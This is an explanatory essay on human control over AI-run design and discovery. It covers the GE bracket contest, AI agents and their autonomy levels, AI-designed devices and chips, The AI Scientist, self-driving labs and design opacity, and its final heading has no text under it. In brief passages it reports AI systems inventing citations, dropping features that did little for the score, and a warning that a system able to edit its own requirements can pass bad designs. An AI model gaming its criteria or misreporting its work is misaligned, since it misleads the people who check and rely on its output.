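# Human control over invention, design and discovery when AI runs the chain from idea to finished object

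## The steps from idea to object, and the decisions in each

Human control over invention and design means that people choose what to make, judge whether the result is fit for use, and can stop it if it is not. Engineers and scientists have long used computers for some of the work in between, such as drawing parts and calculating stresses. AI systems now do much more of it, including proposing hypotheses, writing specifications, designing devices and chips, running experiments and checking results.

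This change raises three questions. Can people oversee a technology they do not fully understand? Why should a named person still sign for a design or a batch when a machine has done the work behind it, and what does the signature achieve? How much of inventing and designing remains human work? The answers differ along the production chain because its stages involve quite different decisions. The stages from idea to object are goal, specification, concept, detailed design, verification, release, manufacture and inspection.

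### One bracket, from goal to inspection

In June 2013 General Electric (GE), a maker of jet engines, invited the public to redesign a titanium bracket that sits on the outside of an engine. It ran the contest with GrabCAD, an online community of engineers. People designed every entry, and most of the decisions are on public record.

GE's designers chose the goal. They looked through several engine parts, picked the bracket, and asked for less weight. *The GE Aircraft Engine Bracket Challenge* (Carter, Erno and colleagues) estimated that an airline would save just over $380,000 a year in fuel by removing one pound from each of its aircraft. When GE (2013) announced the winner, it described the aim as a bracket 30 percent lighter that kept its strength and stiffness. If a company picks the wrong part at this step, the money is wasted even if every later step goes perfectly.

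The next step was the specification, the written statement of what a design must do and which limits it must respect. GrabCAD's *GE jet engine bracket challenge* page gives it in full. The bracket had to be made of the titanium alloy Ti-6Al-4V, have walls at least 0.050 inches thick, use four bolts and a pin in fixed places, and fit inside the outline of the old part. It also had to bear four static loads, including 8,000 pounds straight up and 9,500 pounds at 42 degrees from vertical. That angle was wrong or unclear at first. A reader noticed that the text and the drawing disagreed, and the organisers changed the text to 30 degrees from horizontal, then corrected it again to 42 degrees from vertical. This took a few edits to a web page. After the deadline, it would have meant recalculating every entry, and some designers would have shaped their brackets for the wrong force.

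The concept is the general idea of the shape, and the designers were free to choose it. Whalen, Beyene and Mueller (2021), in *SimJEB*, sorted the entries into solid blocks, flat plates, arches, "butterflies", slender beams and a remainder. They simulated 381 of the designs to find those with the best trade-off between weight and stiffness. All six groups had at least one design among the best, so the specification left designers a real choice of concept. The winner, M Arie Kurniawan, who runs a small engineering firm in Indonesia, started from the H-shaped beam because it can take both vertical and horizontal loads. A designer who picks a poor concept wastes all the drawing that follows from it. Whalen and colleagues cite an estimate that the 320 entrants together put in about 14 person-years.

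In detailed design, the engineer sets every dimension in a computer-aided design (CAD) program. In one contest, several promising designs failed because part of each extended beyond the permitted outline, and the judges found this only after the contest had closed. Carter and colleagues thought an automatic check at upload would have let the designers fix the problem in time.

Verification is the check that a design meets its specification. GE's judges ranked the entries by volume and, starting with the lightest, ran a finite element analysis on each, which divides the part into many small pieces and calculates the stress in each piece. They rejected any bracket whose peak stress exceeded 131,000 pounds per square inch, the point at which the alloy bends permanently. The published requirements set no safety margin beyond that, though entrants asked about one. Many of the light designs failed,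 and some of their designers had evidently never run the analysis. Nearly 700 designs had arrived, and checking them was the bottleneck. Carter and colleagues write that the judges "were simply overwhelmed".

A contest has no real equivalent of release, the step at which an organisation lets a design go to the workshop. NASA's *Engineering Drawing and Document Requirements* (2022), the rulebook of the agency's Langley centre, is a better guide to this step. At Langley, release is a recorded sign-off by which a named person or body accepts the design. Before release, a second engineer, the checker, reviews the drawing for missing details and for whether a workshop can make the part. The checker's name then goes into the drawing's title block, as LibreTexts' *The Role of Peer Review in Engineering Design* explains. The head of the responsible unit, or a delegate, approves the release. That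 approval "in no way relieves" the engineer, designer and drafter of their own responsibility for the part's soundness, and any later revision normally needs the same signatures as the original.

Manufacture also involves decisions. GE 3D-printed the ten finalists from titanium powder, and a manufacturing engineer decided where each part needed temporary supports. The team also printed test pieces alongside the brackets and pulled them apart to confirm that the metal was as strong as the specification assumed. Then it load-tested the brackets. All ten had passed the simulation, but GE reported that one failed, and Carter and colleagues found permanent bending in some of the others. Kurniawan's bracket held, and it weighed 327 grams, compared with 2,033 for the original.

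Inspectors compare the finished part with the approved drawing, and a defect they miss goes into service. Langley's inspectors must use the latest approved version, because a part that matches an outdated drawing is wrong.

### What a late discovery costs

Engineers commonly hold that the later an error is found, the more it costs to fix. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) estimates the increase for projects on the scale of a large spacecraft or a military aircraft. If an error in the requirements costs 1 unit to fix while engineers are still writing them, it costs 3 to 8 units during design, 7 to 16 during building, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is in operation. The top of that range calls for some caution, because a bracket is far simpler than a spacecraft and one of the study's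 three methods used a hypothetical project.

The rule does not hold everywhere. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) looked for the same effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial rise. All the projects used the same development method, created by the employer of two of the researchers, so the sample is not neutral. Still, the researchers' explanation that modern tools make finished code easy to change is plausible.

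Both results can apply to the bracket, depending on its form at each step. Until release it is a file, and changing it takes little work apart from checking it again. The steep part of the curve probably begins after release, when the bracket is metal, which is a good reason to ask for signatures at that point.

### Meeting the specification and serving the user

Verification is easily confused with validation. NASA's systems engineering handbook describes verification as proof that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements. Validation shows that the product does what its users need, in the place where they will use it.

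The bracket shows how the two can come apart. When GE (2013) presented the ten finalists, it wrote that such brackets "must withstand significant vibrations during flight". The four loads in the specification are all static. One entrant's question on the contest page mentions a dynamic load along one axis, but the list of requirements as it now stands has none. The rules did name long-term durability as a further consideration in judging; the tests that Carter and colleagues describe are static too. So one can imagine a bracket that passes all four load cases, wins on weight, and cracks after some months of shaking on a wing. It would have met its specification and failed its user. (Nobody has reported this of Kurniawan's design.)

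Conversely, some entries that broke the outline rule would probably have fitted on the real engine, and the judges acknowledged this when they disqualified them.

Sources disagree even about the bracket's purpose. According to the contest page and GE's announcements, it supports the engine's weight while crews handle it. Carter and colleagues, most of them GE staff, wrote that it supports the cowling, the engine's outer cover, during service. These are different jobs with different loads. Simulation can't settle which is right, because it starts from the loads someone has entered. Finding a missing load takes knowledge from outside the specification, for instance from a mechanic who has lifted an engine by that bracket.

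Stating requirements fully matters more when a machine does the designing. *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues, 2025) warns about requirements so obvious to people that nobody writes them down. In the paper's example, a coating of toxic "forever chemicals" looks like a good choice for a rain jacket if water resistance is the only criterion. The paper also recommends keeping task setting, execution and validation separate, because a system that can change the requirements can make any bad design count as valid.

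### The matching steps in discovery

Scientific work follows a similar chain, from question through hypothesis, method, experiment and interpretation to publication. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) proposes who should decide what in each phase of research, on the deliberately strong assumption that AI does the core tasks better than people. The table lists these proposals beside the steps of the production chain.

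| Making an object | Making a discovery | Who should decide, according to Heidari and Mohseni |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Question | Institutions and affected communities set priorities; a named researcher answers for the question |
| Concept | Hypothesis | AI may propose; the researcher chooses |
| Specification and detailed design | Method | The researcher, who must understand a method before adopting it |
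| Manufacture | Experiment | Depends on the field: AI may screen a body of literature but cannot stand in for an ethnographer |
| Verification | Check that the result reproduces | AI may do most of this if the researchers understand the work |
| Validation | Interpretation | The researcher keeps the final judgment |
| Release | Peer review and publication | A human reviewer, whose name the editor knows, answers for the recommendation |

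The match is inexact in places. Heidari and Mohseni use "validation" for the check that results reproduce, which an engineer would call verification. A bracket designer also knows beforehand what success looks like, whereas a researcher may learn from an experiment that the question was a poor one. Late errors do different damage too, because a wrong finding undermines whatever other researchers have built on it by the time somebody notices.

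### What an AI agent is

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text and often images and produces more text. On its own it can describe a bracket but cannot open a CAD program. An AI agent is a language model combined with ordinary software that turns its output into actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and act in an environment. The programs an agent uses to act are called tools, such as a web browser, a program that runs code, or one that moves the mouse and presses keys.

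An agent works in a loop. The surrounding software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model writes a command. The software carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which writes the next command. The loop runs until the model reports that the task is finished, or until a person or a preset limit ends it.

For the bracket, the model might write a short script that makes a CAD program build the shape, and a command that sends it to a stress simulation. Suppose the peak stress is 140,000 pounds per square inch, which is above the limit. The model then writes a script that thickens the arm where the stress peaked, and runs the simulation again. Computer-controlled laboratory equipment works the same way. The model specifies volumes, temperatures and times, a robot or instrument carries out the steps, and the readings come back as data. A person has to load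 the samples if no robot can.

Such a loop can test hundreds of shapes, but only against the four loads on the list. In 2013, the human entrants posted many questions on the contest page about angles, safety factors and the mating part, and GrabCAD added requirements in response. Göpfert and colleagues therefore want design systems to ask for clarification when something is unclear.

Feng and colleagues use "agency" for an agent's capacity to carry out intended actions, which grows with its tools, and "autonomy" for the extent to which its developers designed it to run without its user. Developers can choose the level of autonomy separately from the tools. They can let an agent that can only call a calculator run all day unattended, and require one with access to a titanium printer to ask before every move.

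### Doing, approving and supervising

A person can take part in any step of the chain in three ways. They can do the work, as Kurniawan did. They can approve it, as a checker or a head of unit does, so that nothing proceeds until they say yes. Or they can supervise it, watching the work as it proceeds, with the power to stop it. Only approval and supervision are forms of oversight, which means watching a process with the ability and authority to correct, reject or stop it.

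Langley's drawing rules give a small example of moving from approval to supervision. When a project is about to miss a delivery date, the design engineer may mark a change in red on the workshop's drawing, and fabrication continues at once. The people who approved the original drawing must hear of the change within three business days and may still reject it. If they do, the workshop may have to scrap or rework the part. Supervision avoids the delay of prior approval, but mistakes can do damage before anyone objects.

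Feng and colleagues draw finer distinctions for AI agents. The user may be an operator, who directs everything; a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work; a consultant, whom the agent asks for advice; an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential; or an observer. The observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but cannot change the agent's course, so this supervision is very limited.

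People who work with AI agents seem to move from approving each step to supervising as they gain experience. Anthropic, an AI company, studied how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approved fewer individual steps and let the agent run longer, with the longest sessions passing forty minutes, but interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. These findings come from programming, where a user can usually undo a bad step. It is much less certain how far they apply to a workshop or a laboratory, where a bad step can use up the metal or the sample.

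## How much of the chain machines now run

People made every decision about GE's bracket. In several projects of 2025 and 2026, AI systems took over many consecutive steps, in one case from a page of requirements to a finished chip layout. Most of the published accounts come from companies that sell AI, and their headline figures (a week, twelve hours, nine months) each cover a different part of the chain. This section therefore goes through the projects step by step, separating what the machine did from what people did.

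### A device designed in under a week

OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* (3 November 2026) describes how the company's hardware team used its GPT-6 Astra model to design a device for talking to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (2026), a Chinese news report, the team wanted to see whether the model could create a device without anyone directly editing the design.

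The model did a large share of the work. OpenAI used GPT-6 for the specification step, working out what the device had to do. Astra then developed the device's look, borrowing from games, toys and an earlier OpenAI collaboration with the company Work Louder. It designed the case and the internal structures that hold the components, chose the electronic parts, and laid out a circuit board to fit the space. It also designed the user interface and wrote the firmware, the software built into the device. Two staff members ran the project on the side and had a design in less than a week. A contract manufacturer then built a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

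The prototypes were not ready for production. Astra had not always accounted for the limits of the manufacturer's equipment, for tolerances (how far a part's dimensions may differ from the drawing), or for details that matter in assembly. The device still needed several rounds of review and changes.

Like the missing vibration load on the bracket, these faults depend on facts from outside the CAD file, here about a particular supplier's machines and assembly line. A human engineer new to that supplier might well have made some of the same mistakes, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem came from the model's ability and how much from missing information. OpenAI treats the problem as a weakness to fix in future models. A newer internal model has scored 0.875 on BenchCAD 2.0, compared with Astra's 0.594. According to 凤凰网, that test involves rebuilding 3D parts and assemblies and identifying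 connections on circuit boards, so a much higher score would not show that a model knows what a given factory can make.

People can also shape a design "without direct human edits", since someone who tells the model to move a button changes the design without touching the file. Two people spent up to a week on the project, and presumably spent some of that time giving such instructions. They had also chosen the project, and they worked for a company that wanted to show what its model could do.

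### A processor from 219 words

Designing a chip suits an AI agent better than designing a gadget, because all the work before manufacturing is done in files. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an agent of the same name, built by their company, Verkor. It designed a small processor called VerCore in 12 hours, and the only instructions people gave it were in a 219-word document.

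Those words settled a good deal. They specified a core (the part of a processor that carries out instructions) that follows RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor understands. The core had to have a five-stage pipeline, which works on up to five instructions at once, each at a different stage. It had to average no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, and its target speed was 1.6 gigahertz. They also specified the layout software and how the agent should check its work, by comparing the design with Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor.

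The agent began with a written design proposal, and a subagent reviewed parts of it. The review of the multiplier listed two "major concerns" under the verdict "approve with minor concerns". Next the agent wrote the circuit in a hardware description language, along with a test for each module. Then it ran the same programs on the simulated circuit and on Spike, and looked for the first point where the two differed.

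In one bug the agent found this way, the third value that VerCore wrote to its registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, was wrong. The agent traced the error through the recorded signals to a jump instruction. After a jump, a pipelined processor must discard the instructions it has already fetched from the old path, but VerCore was executing one of them. The agent identified the faulty logic and described the fix.

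Once the test programs passed, the agent used timing reports to redesign the slow parts. The redesign included a fast multiplier and a way of passing results forward early, neither of which was in the 219 words. The finished core reached 1.48 gigahertz, short of the target. It scored 3261 on CoreMark, a standard test of processor speed. Krishna and colleagues compare that score with that of an Intel Celeron from mid-2011.

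The VerCore layout is described as ready for tape-out, the release of a finished design to the factory. Its file format is suitable, but a factory could not make the chip from this layout because it uses ASAP7, an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process and belongs to no real production line. Nobody has reported a physical VerCore, so the evidence that it works comes from simulation.

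Comparing the simulated design with Spike is a real check, because people wrote Spike independently of the agent. But the agent wrote the test setup around it, and a handful of programs tests only some of the situations a processor can get into. Krishna and colleagues write that "vibe chip design" is not an option for a commercial chip that ships in millions. A single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars, and verification often takes more than half of a chip's budget.

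VerCore is far smaller and simpler than a leading-edge chip, so its 12 hours are not comparable to the 18 to 36 months quoted for one. A leading-edge chip costs more than $400 million and occupies hundreds of engineers, while VerCore's layout fits in a square 70 micrometres wide, not counting the memory caches. Verkor did show that an agent can get through the whole sequence of design steps without a person stepping in, including going back to change the circuit when the layout turned out too slow. People wrote the requirements, supplied the simulator and manuals, and decided when to stop. The agent could have gone on improving the core indefinitely, but the team ended the run after it had used a certain amount of text.

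### Jalapeño, a chip that went to the factory

OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, has got further down the chain, but people did much more of the work. It is an accelerator, a chip that does one kind of computing very fast, in this case running trained language models. OpenAI (2026) announced it in June with Broadcom, a chip company. By then samples were running in the laboratory at the speed and power planned for production.

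OpenAI designed the architecture. Broadcom turned it into silicon and supplied the networking, and Celestica, a manufacturer, worked on boards and racks. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) describes the same split, with OpenAI doing the core design and Broadcom contributing specific knowledge. The announcement doesn't give the size of the team. Reuters reported in February 2025 that OpenAI's in-house chip team had doubled to 40 people, but that figure doesn't include Broadcom's engineers. Without their number, outsiders can't work out how much labour the chip took.

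The development time is even less clear. OpenAI's summary said the chip went "from design to production" in nine months, but further down OpenAI wrote that the nine months ran from initial design to tape-out. Tape-out comes months before production, because a factory needs that time to turn a layout into chips. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) put the start of design work in mid-2024, when OpenAI was first hiring the team. In *Inside OpenAI's First Chip* (Lorica, 2026), the podcaster Ben Lorica told Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, that people variously spoke of nine, 16 or 19 months.

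These counts are probably compatible. Sixteen to 19 months from mid-2024 puts tape-out between autumn 2025 and early 2026, which fits with working samples by June. The nine months would then exclude hiring and early thinking about the architecture. If so, the fast part came after people had decided what kind of chip they wanted.

It is also unclear how much of the speed came from AI. OpenAI credited its models with accelerating "parts of the design and optimization process", but also credited Broadcom's expertise and close work between its software and hardware teams. Tom's Hardware noted at the time that the companies had not made clear whether they used AI extensively. The same people did not design an equivalent of Jalapeño without AI for comparison, so the question may never get a good answer.

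日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、自社AIで半導体の回路設計を改良 AMDの主力GPU設計で最大14％向上* (2026), a Japanese news report, sets out the details OpenAI published on 18 November 2026 about what its models had contributed to the chip design. OpenAI began using models on the design in early 2025. The models looked for other ways to build the arithmetic circuits and for places where circuits could share parts. The design team estimated that these changes cut the area of the basic circuit cells by about 13 percent in the unit that does many calculations in parallel. In the unit that multiplies matrices, the reduction was about 10 percent. One multiplier there became 15 percent smaller and took one clock cycle instead of two. The team confirmed on prototype chips that the changes worked.

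OpenAI then applied the method to designs from AMD, another chip maker. Its models rewrote the code that describes the circuits of AMD's main graphics processor, and software from the design-tool company Synopsys checked that the rewritten parts still behaved like the originals. The best improvement in the combined measure of power, speed and area was 14 percent, on a design that AMD's engineers had already optimised carefully. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it has sent for manufacture. All these figures come from OpenAI, and 日本時事新聞 could not find confirmation from AMD.

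This is a narrower job than Verkor gave its agent, and it may be the more important one commercially. The original circuit serves as a complete specification of what the new one must do. Software can therefore judge each change without an engineer having to follow the model's reasoning, and the company still decides which changes to build. (What a tape-out approval commits a company to is a matter of sign-off.)

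OpenAI also compared its models on two small open-source RISC-V cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In the first test, a model received the existing design and had to make it execute more instructions per second. A design that failed the simulated checks, or grew to more than 16 times the original area, scored zero. OpenAI ran the remaining designs on tasks the model hadn't seen, and scored them against the fastest design produced under the same conditions, which counted as 1.0. Its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest average on both cores. On PicoRV32 it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the talking device.

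In the second test, the models received only written requirements and a template for the core's outside connections, and had to design the data flow inside it. All five models scored higher on this test than when improving the existing design. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged more than 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex. OpenAI scored 9,881 runs across both tests.

OpenAI attributes part of the gap to the written requirements, which let a model leave out features of the original cores that did little for the score, such as performance counters and some extra instructions. Someone who buys the core may need them. OpenAI suggests making those features compulsory, tightening the area limit and measuring speed after the circuit has a real layout. Until then, the higher scores are weak evidence that the human designs were holding the models back, or that a machine should start a commercial core from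 scratch.

### A paper that passed peer review

Computer science research, like chip design, consists mostly of files. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that produces whole papers about machine learning. It generates ideas, discards those too close to published work, writes and runs the experiment code, draws the graphs, writes the text and reviews the result.

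The team tested it on a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. People gave the system the workshop's theme, which was the limitations of deep learning and ideas that had failed to overcome them, and submitted three papers it wrote. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from a machine, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put its average above the acceptance threshold, and the other two fell below it.

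The workshop never published the paper. The team had decided beforehand to withdraw every machine-written submission, whatever the reviewers thought, because the field had no standards yet for disclosing such work. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the paper.

The workshop was also easier to get into than the main conference, accepting 70 percent of submissions against 32 percent. Yamada and colleagues reviewed the three papers themselves and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference. They list naive ideas, faulty code and invented citations among the system's common failures. The models in that experiment are now old, and the team found that better models produced better papers. The quality of these papers is therefore a poor guide to what such a system could write in late 2026, but the finding about the division of labour should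 hold up for longer.

People did not change any of the text or code, but they did pick the most promising outputs at each stage. They chose the final three papers by checking that the idea suited the theme, that the code did what the paper claimed, and that the formatting was right. Yamada and colleagues argue that the same papers would have come out without this filtering, among many others and at greater cost. That is a fair answer about the writing, but it leaves open who would have found the three papers among the rest. Deciding which work deserves a reader's time is a large part of a senior researcher's job.

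The system's own automated reviewer was about as accurate overall as human reviewers, but it tended to make the opposite error. On papers from 2025 it reached 66 percent, averaged over the papers that the conference had accepted and those it had rejected, and human reviewers in an earlier experiment also reached 66 percent. The human reviewers wrongly accepted 17 percent of the papers that should have failed and wrongly rejected 52 percent of those that should have passed. The automated reviewer wrongly accepted 52 percent and wrongly rejected about 17 percent. A journal that relied on it to filter submissions would let through about half of the weak papers it received, which is a problem when machines can write thousands of papers.

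### Laboratories that choose their next experiment

In a self-driving laboratory, robots and instruments carry out physical experiments, and software chooses the next experiment based on the results so far. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs in chemistry and materials science* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) sorts these laboratories into four levels of autonomy.

At the lowest level, which Volk and Abolhasani call piecewise, software suggests an experiment, and a person takes the suggestion to the equipment and brings the data back. In a semi-closed loop, the equipment and the software communicate directly, but a person still has to do some steps, such as taking a measurement or resetting the apparatus. A closed loop runs experiments, measures the results and chooses the next experiments without anyone stepping in. At the highest level, "self-motivated", a laboratory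 would also set its own scientific objectives. Volk and Abolhasani knew of no such laboratory when they wrote.

The first three levels measure how much fetching and carrying people do. Only the fourth concerns the goal, so a laboratory can be fully closed-loop while a person decides everything about what to look for.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California shows where such a loop can go wrong. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. Software identifies the product and proposes a new recipe if the attempt failed. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman and colleagues, 2024) reexamined the X-ray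 data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. By its analysis, about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms are arranged less regularly than the prediction assumed.

The robots had apparently done their work correctly, but the results were misinterpreted. The loop could not detect the problem because the same software judged whether an attempt had succeeded and guided the next one. The objections came from outside crystallographers.

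OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported in November 2026 that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Researchers usually use specialised biology models for this, and such models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to each of five targets. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

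A success rate of 11 percent is useful for proteins because a laboratory can cheaply test many candidates at once and discard the failures. The same rate would be far too low for an engine bracket. Binding is only an early step, though. A protein that binds to its target may still be useless or harmful in the body, and a binding test can't show whether it is.

### A factory with few people in it

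Unattended production is much older than AI agents. In 2003, Null and Caulfield reported in *Fade to Black* that robots at FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, built other robots for up to 30 days at a time without supervision.

John Markoff's *New York Times* article *Skilled Work, Without the Worker* (2012) describes his visit to a Philips factory in Drachten, in the Netherlands, where 128 robot arms, guided by cameras, assembled electric shavers around the clock every day of the year. They moved so fast that Philips kept them in glass cages to protect the people supervising them. Several dozen people worked each shift, about a tenth as many as at a sister factory in China where workers assembled shavers by hand.

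Philips decided which shavers to make and how many, and engineers had planned every movement of the arms in advance. The staff on shift watched over the machines, and presumably someone had to step in when a part jammed. Such a factory can run with almost no people even though its machines make almost none of the decisions. An agent like Design Conductor, by contrast, makes thousands of design decisions but produces no physical object. No publicly documented project has yet combined the two, with a machine taking a product from the first requirement to a production line that runs by itself.

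### Why people are still there

How long people stay involved in a step depends on why they are there. Where the machine does the work badly, as with the device's tolerances, a better model may remove the need for a person. People are likely to stay longer where mistakes are expensive. A chip company that could lose tens of millions of dollars on a bad layout will want someone to check it even if the model is usually right. In other steps people stay because they prefer to decide for themselves, as when the AI Scientist's team withdrew a paper that had passed peer review.

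Legal requirements explain little of why people stayed involved in these projects. The nearest thing to one was a university ethics board's approval of the AI Scientist experiment. None of the products was a medicine, an aircraft or a bridge, for which the rules are much stricter. Who counts as the inventor of a machine-made circuit is a separate legal question. The companies seldom explain why they kept a person in a step, so most of the reasons in the table are inferences from what happened.

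| Step | OpenAI device | VerCore | Jalapeño | AI Scientist | A-Lab | Philips factory, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal or question | People (choice) | People (choice) | People (choice) | People set the theme (choice); AI chose the question | People (choice) | People (choice) |
| Specification or hypothesis | AI | People (choice) | People (choice) | AI; people filtered (cost) | Software, from predicted compounds | People (capability) |
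| Design or method | AI | AI | People, with AI improving some circuits (capability) | AI | AI | People (capability) |
| Verification | People found production faults (capability) | AI, against a simulator people supplied | Software and people (cost) | AI; people checked the code (capability) | AI | People (capability) |
| Release | People (capability) | Never released | People (cost) | People withdrew the papers (choice) | People published (choice) | People (choice) |
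| Manufacture or experiment | Contract manufacturer (capability) | Never made | Chip factory | AI | Robots | Robots; people supervised (capability) |
| Inspection or interpretation | People (capability) | None | People tested samples (cost) | AI wrote; human reviewers judged (choice) | AI, then outside experts disagreed (capability) | Not documented |

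## What it means to understand a machine-made design or result

The crystallographers who objected to the A-Lab's claims worked from the same X-ray data as its software. They caught the mistake because they could also explain why a known compound would produce those patterns. Understanding a result in this sense takes more than a true belief about it.

Suppose an engineer asks a very reliable program whether a bracket will bear 8,000 pounds, and the program correctly answers yes. The engineer now knows that the bracket will hold. But if a colleague asks which arm carries most of the load, or what would happen if that arm were thinner, the engineer has to go back to the program. Heidari and Mohseni distinguish knowledge, which people can get from someone else's word, from understanding, which requires them to grasp the matter themselves.

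*Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) explains a practical test for such a grasp, proposed by the philosopher Henk de Regt. By this test, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's typical consequences without doing the exact calculation. An experienced engineer passes the test for the bracket because they can tell that thinning an arm will raise the stress in it, even if they need a simulation to find out by how much. The test is useful because it checks what people can do rather than relying on their feeling of insight, which can be wrong.

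Heidari and Mohseni divide a research community's understanding into three abilities. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim along with its assumptions, methods and limits. For the bracket, that includes saying which loads the calculation left out. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge a claim and, if necessary, reject it. Capability retention is the ability to keep using the skills the community needs without depending wholly on one AI system, so that engineers could still design a bracket if the program disappeared. Heidari and Mohseni expect comprehension to survive heavy use of AI fairly often, and the other two abilities to suffer first.

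Nobody needs all three abilities for every part of a jet engine. One engineer may know the alloy and another the loads. Heidari and Mohseni count this shared knowledge as understanding as long as the people involved can question one another and teach newcomers.

### Opaque to whom, and when

The philosopher Paul Humphreys described the opposite condition, epistemic opacity. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, paraphrases him as saying that a process is opaque when the person responsible for a decision cannot follow the process step by step from input to output in time to decide. The obstacle is therefore partly the time required. An engineer could in principle repeat an engine's finite element analysis by hand, but the engine would be obsolete before the calculation was finished. Crooked Timber adds that this opacity is not unique to AI, since people's minds are often opaque to one another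 in the same way.

Boge, a philosopher of science, builds on Humphreys to distinguish degrees of opacity. A process is opaque to people who do not know everything relevant about it, and essentially opaque to people who cannot. Boge and Paul Grünke added a stronger degree, fundamental opacity, for a process that no one could know fully. Under all these definitions, anyone who calls a process opaque has to specify to whom, and often at what date.

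A product can be understandable even when the model that designed it is opaque. A language model computes with billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them why VerCore has the multiplier it has. But the circuit is written in a hardware description language that chip engineers read every day. Similarly, if a model had drawn the winning bracket, GE's judges could have run the same stress analysis and load tests, because they needed to know only the bracket's shape and alloy.

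A bare prediction is harder to judge independently of its source. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's folded shape but does not give the principles behind it. A biologist who uses that shape before anyone has measured it has to rely on the program's past accuracy, so the model's opacity matters a great deal here.

### A circuit that its diagram does not explain

Conversely, a design process that anyone can follow can produce something nobody understands. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose connections software can rearrange. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. The algorithm loaded random arrangements into a real chip, scored how well each one separated the tones, and made the next generation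 by mixing and slightly changing the best. After several thousand generations, it produced an arrangement that worked almost perfectly.

Thompson had given the algorithm 100 cells of the chip and no clock, which an engineer would normally want for measuring time. Fewer than 40 of the cells mattered. Some of those had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he disabled them. He suspected they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in a circuit diagram. The same arrangement also worked less well in another part of the chip.

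Thompson could explain from the start how the algorithm had found the circuit, but not how the circuit told the tones apart. He and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later probed it and explained part of its behaviour. A complete list of connections was not enough to explain the circuit, because the algorithm had scored the arrangements on one physical chip and nothing in the score discouraged reliance on that chip's peculiarities. An engineer who designs from textbook components avoids such reliance almost automatically.

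### Radio chips and gravitational-wave detectors

Small patterns of metal in radio chips guide and combine high-frequency signals. Engineers usually assemble them from familiar shapes such as coils and straight lines. In late 2024 Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and its collaborators described a program that treats the metal as a grid of pixels and searches for patterns that perform well. It uses a neural network to estimate how each pattern will behave. The resulting patterns look random, and Sengupta said, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

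That is true only in a narrow sense. The physics is more than a century old, and engineers can simulate, build and measure any of these patterns. But they can't point to a patch of metal and say what it is for, or predict without a simulation what would happen if they removed it. The patterns fail de Regt's test even though anyone who runs the calculation can find out everything about how they behave.

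Mario Krenn, a physicist who uses AI to design experiments, met the same difficulty with gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny distortions of space caused by events such as two stars merging. Hundreds of researchers had spent 20 to 30 years on the existing designs. Krenn and two colleagues, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, used AI to find more than a dozen designs that should, in theory, be more sensitive. Other software or a person working by hand could confirm the calculations. But Krenn and Champion report that after half a year of analysis, the physicists still could not see the general idea that made the designs work.

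Krenn's group had done better with quantum optics, the study of light at the level of single particles. Some experiments its programs proposed looked impossible at first but later proved sound, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues recount in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). The group usually needed weeks to work out the physics behind such a design. In 2021 it introduced a program called Theseus, which draws each experiment as a graph (points joined by lines) and removes every line the result does not need. The physicists could generally understand these graphs at once. From one graph they saw why a method of entangling particles with two possible states worked, and they then extended the method to particles with more states.

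This suggests that a design's opacity depends partly on what people ask for. De Regt's test had prompted the group to require solutions that people could apply to new problems, and the program then produced them. It is unclear how widely the approach would work. Quantum-optics experiments happen to fit a simple graph, but a detector several kilometres long may have no equally simple description.

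### Two proofs too long to read

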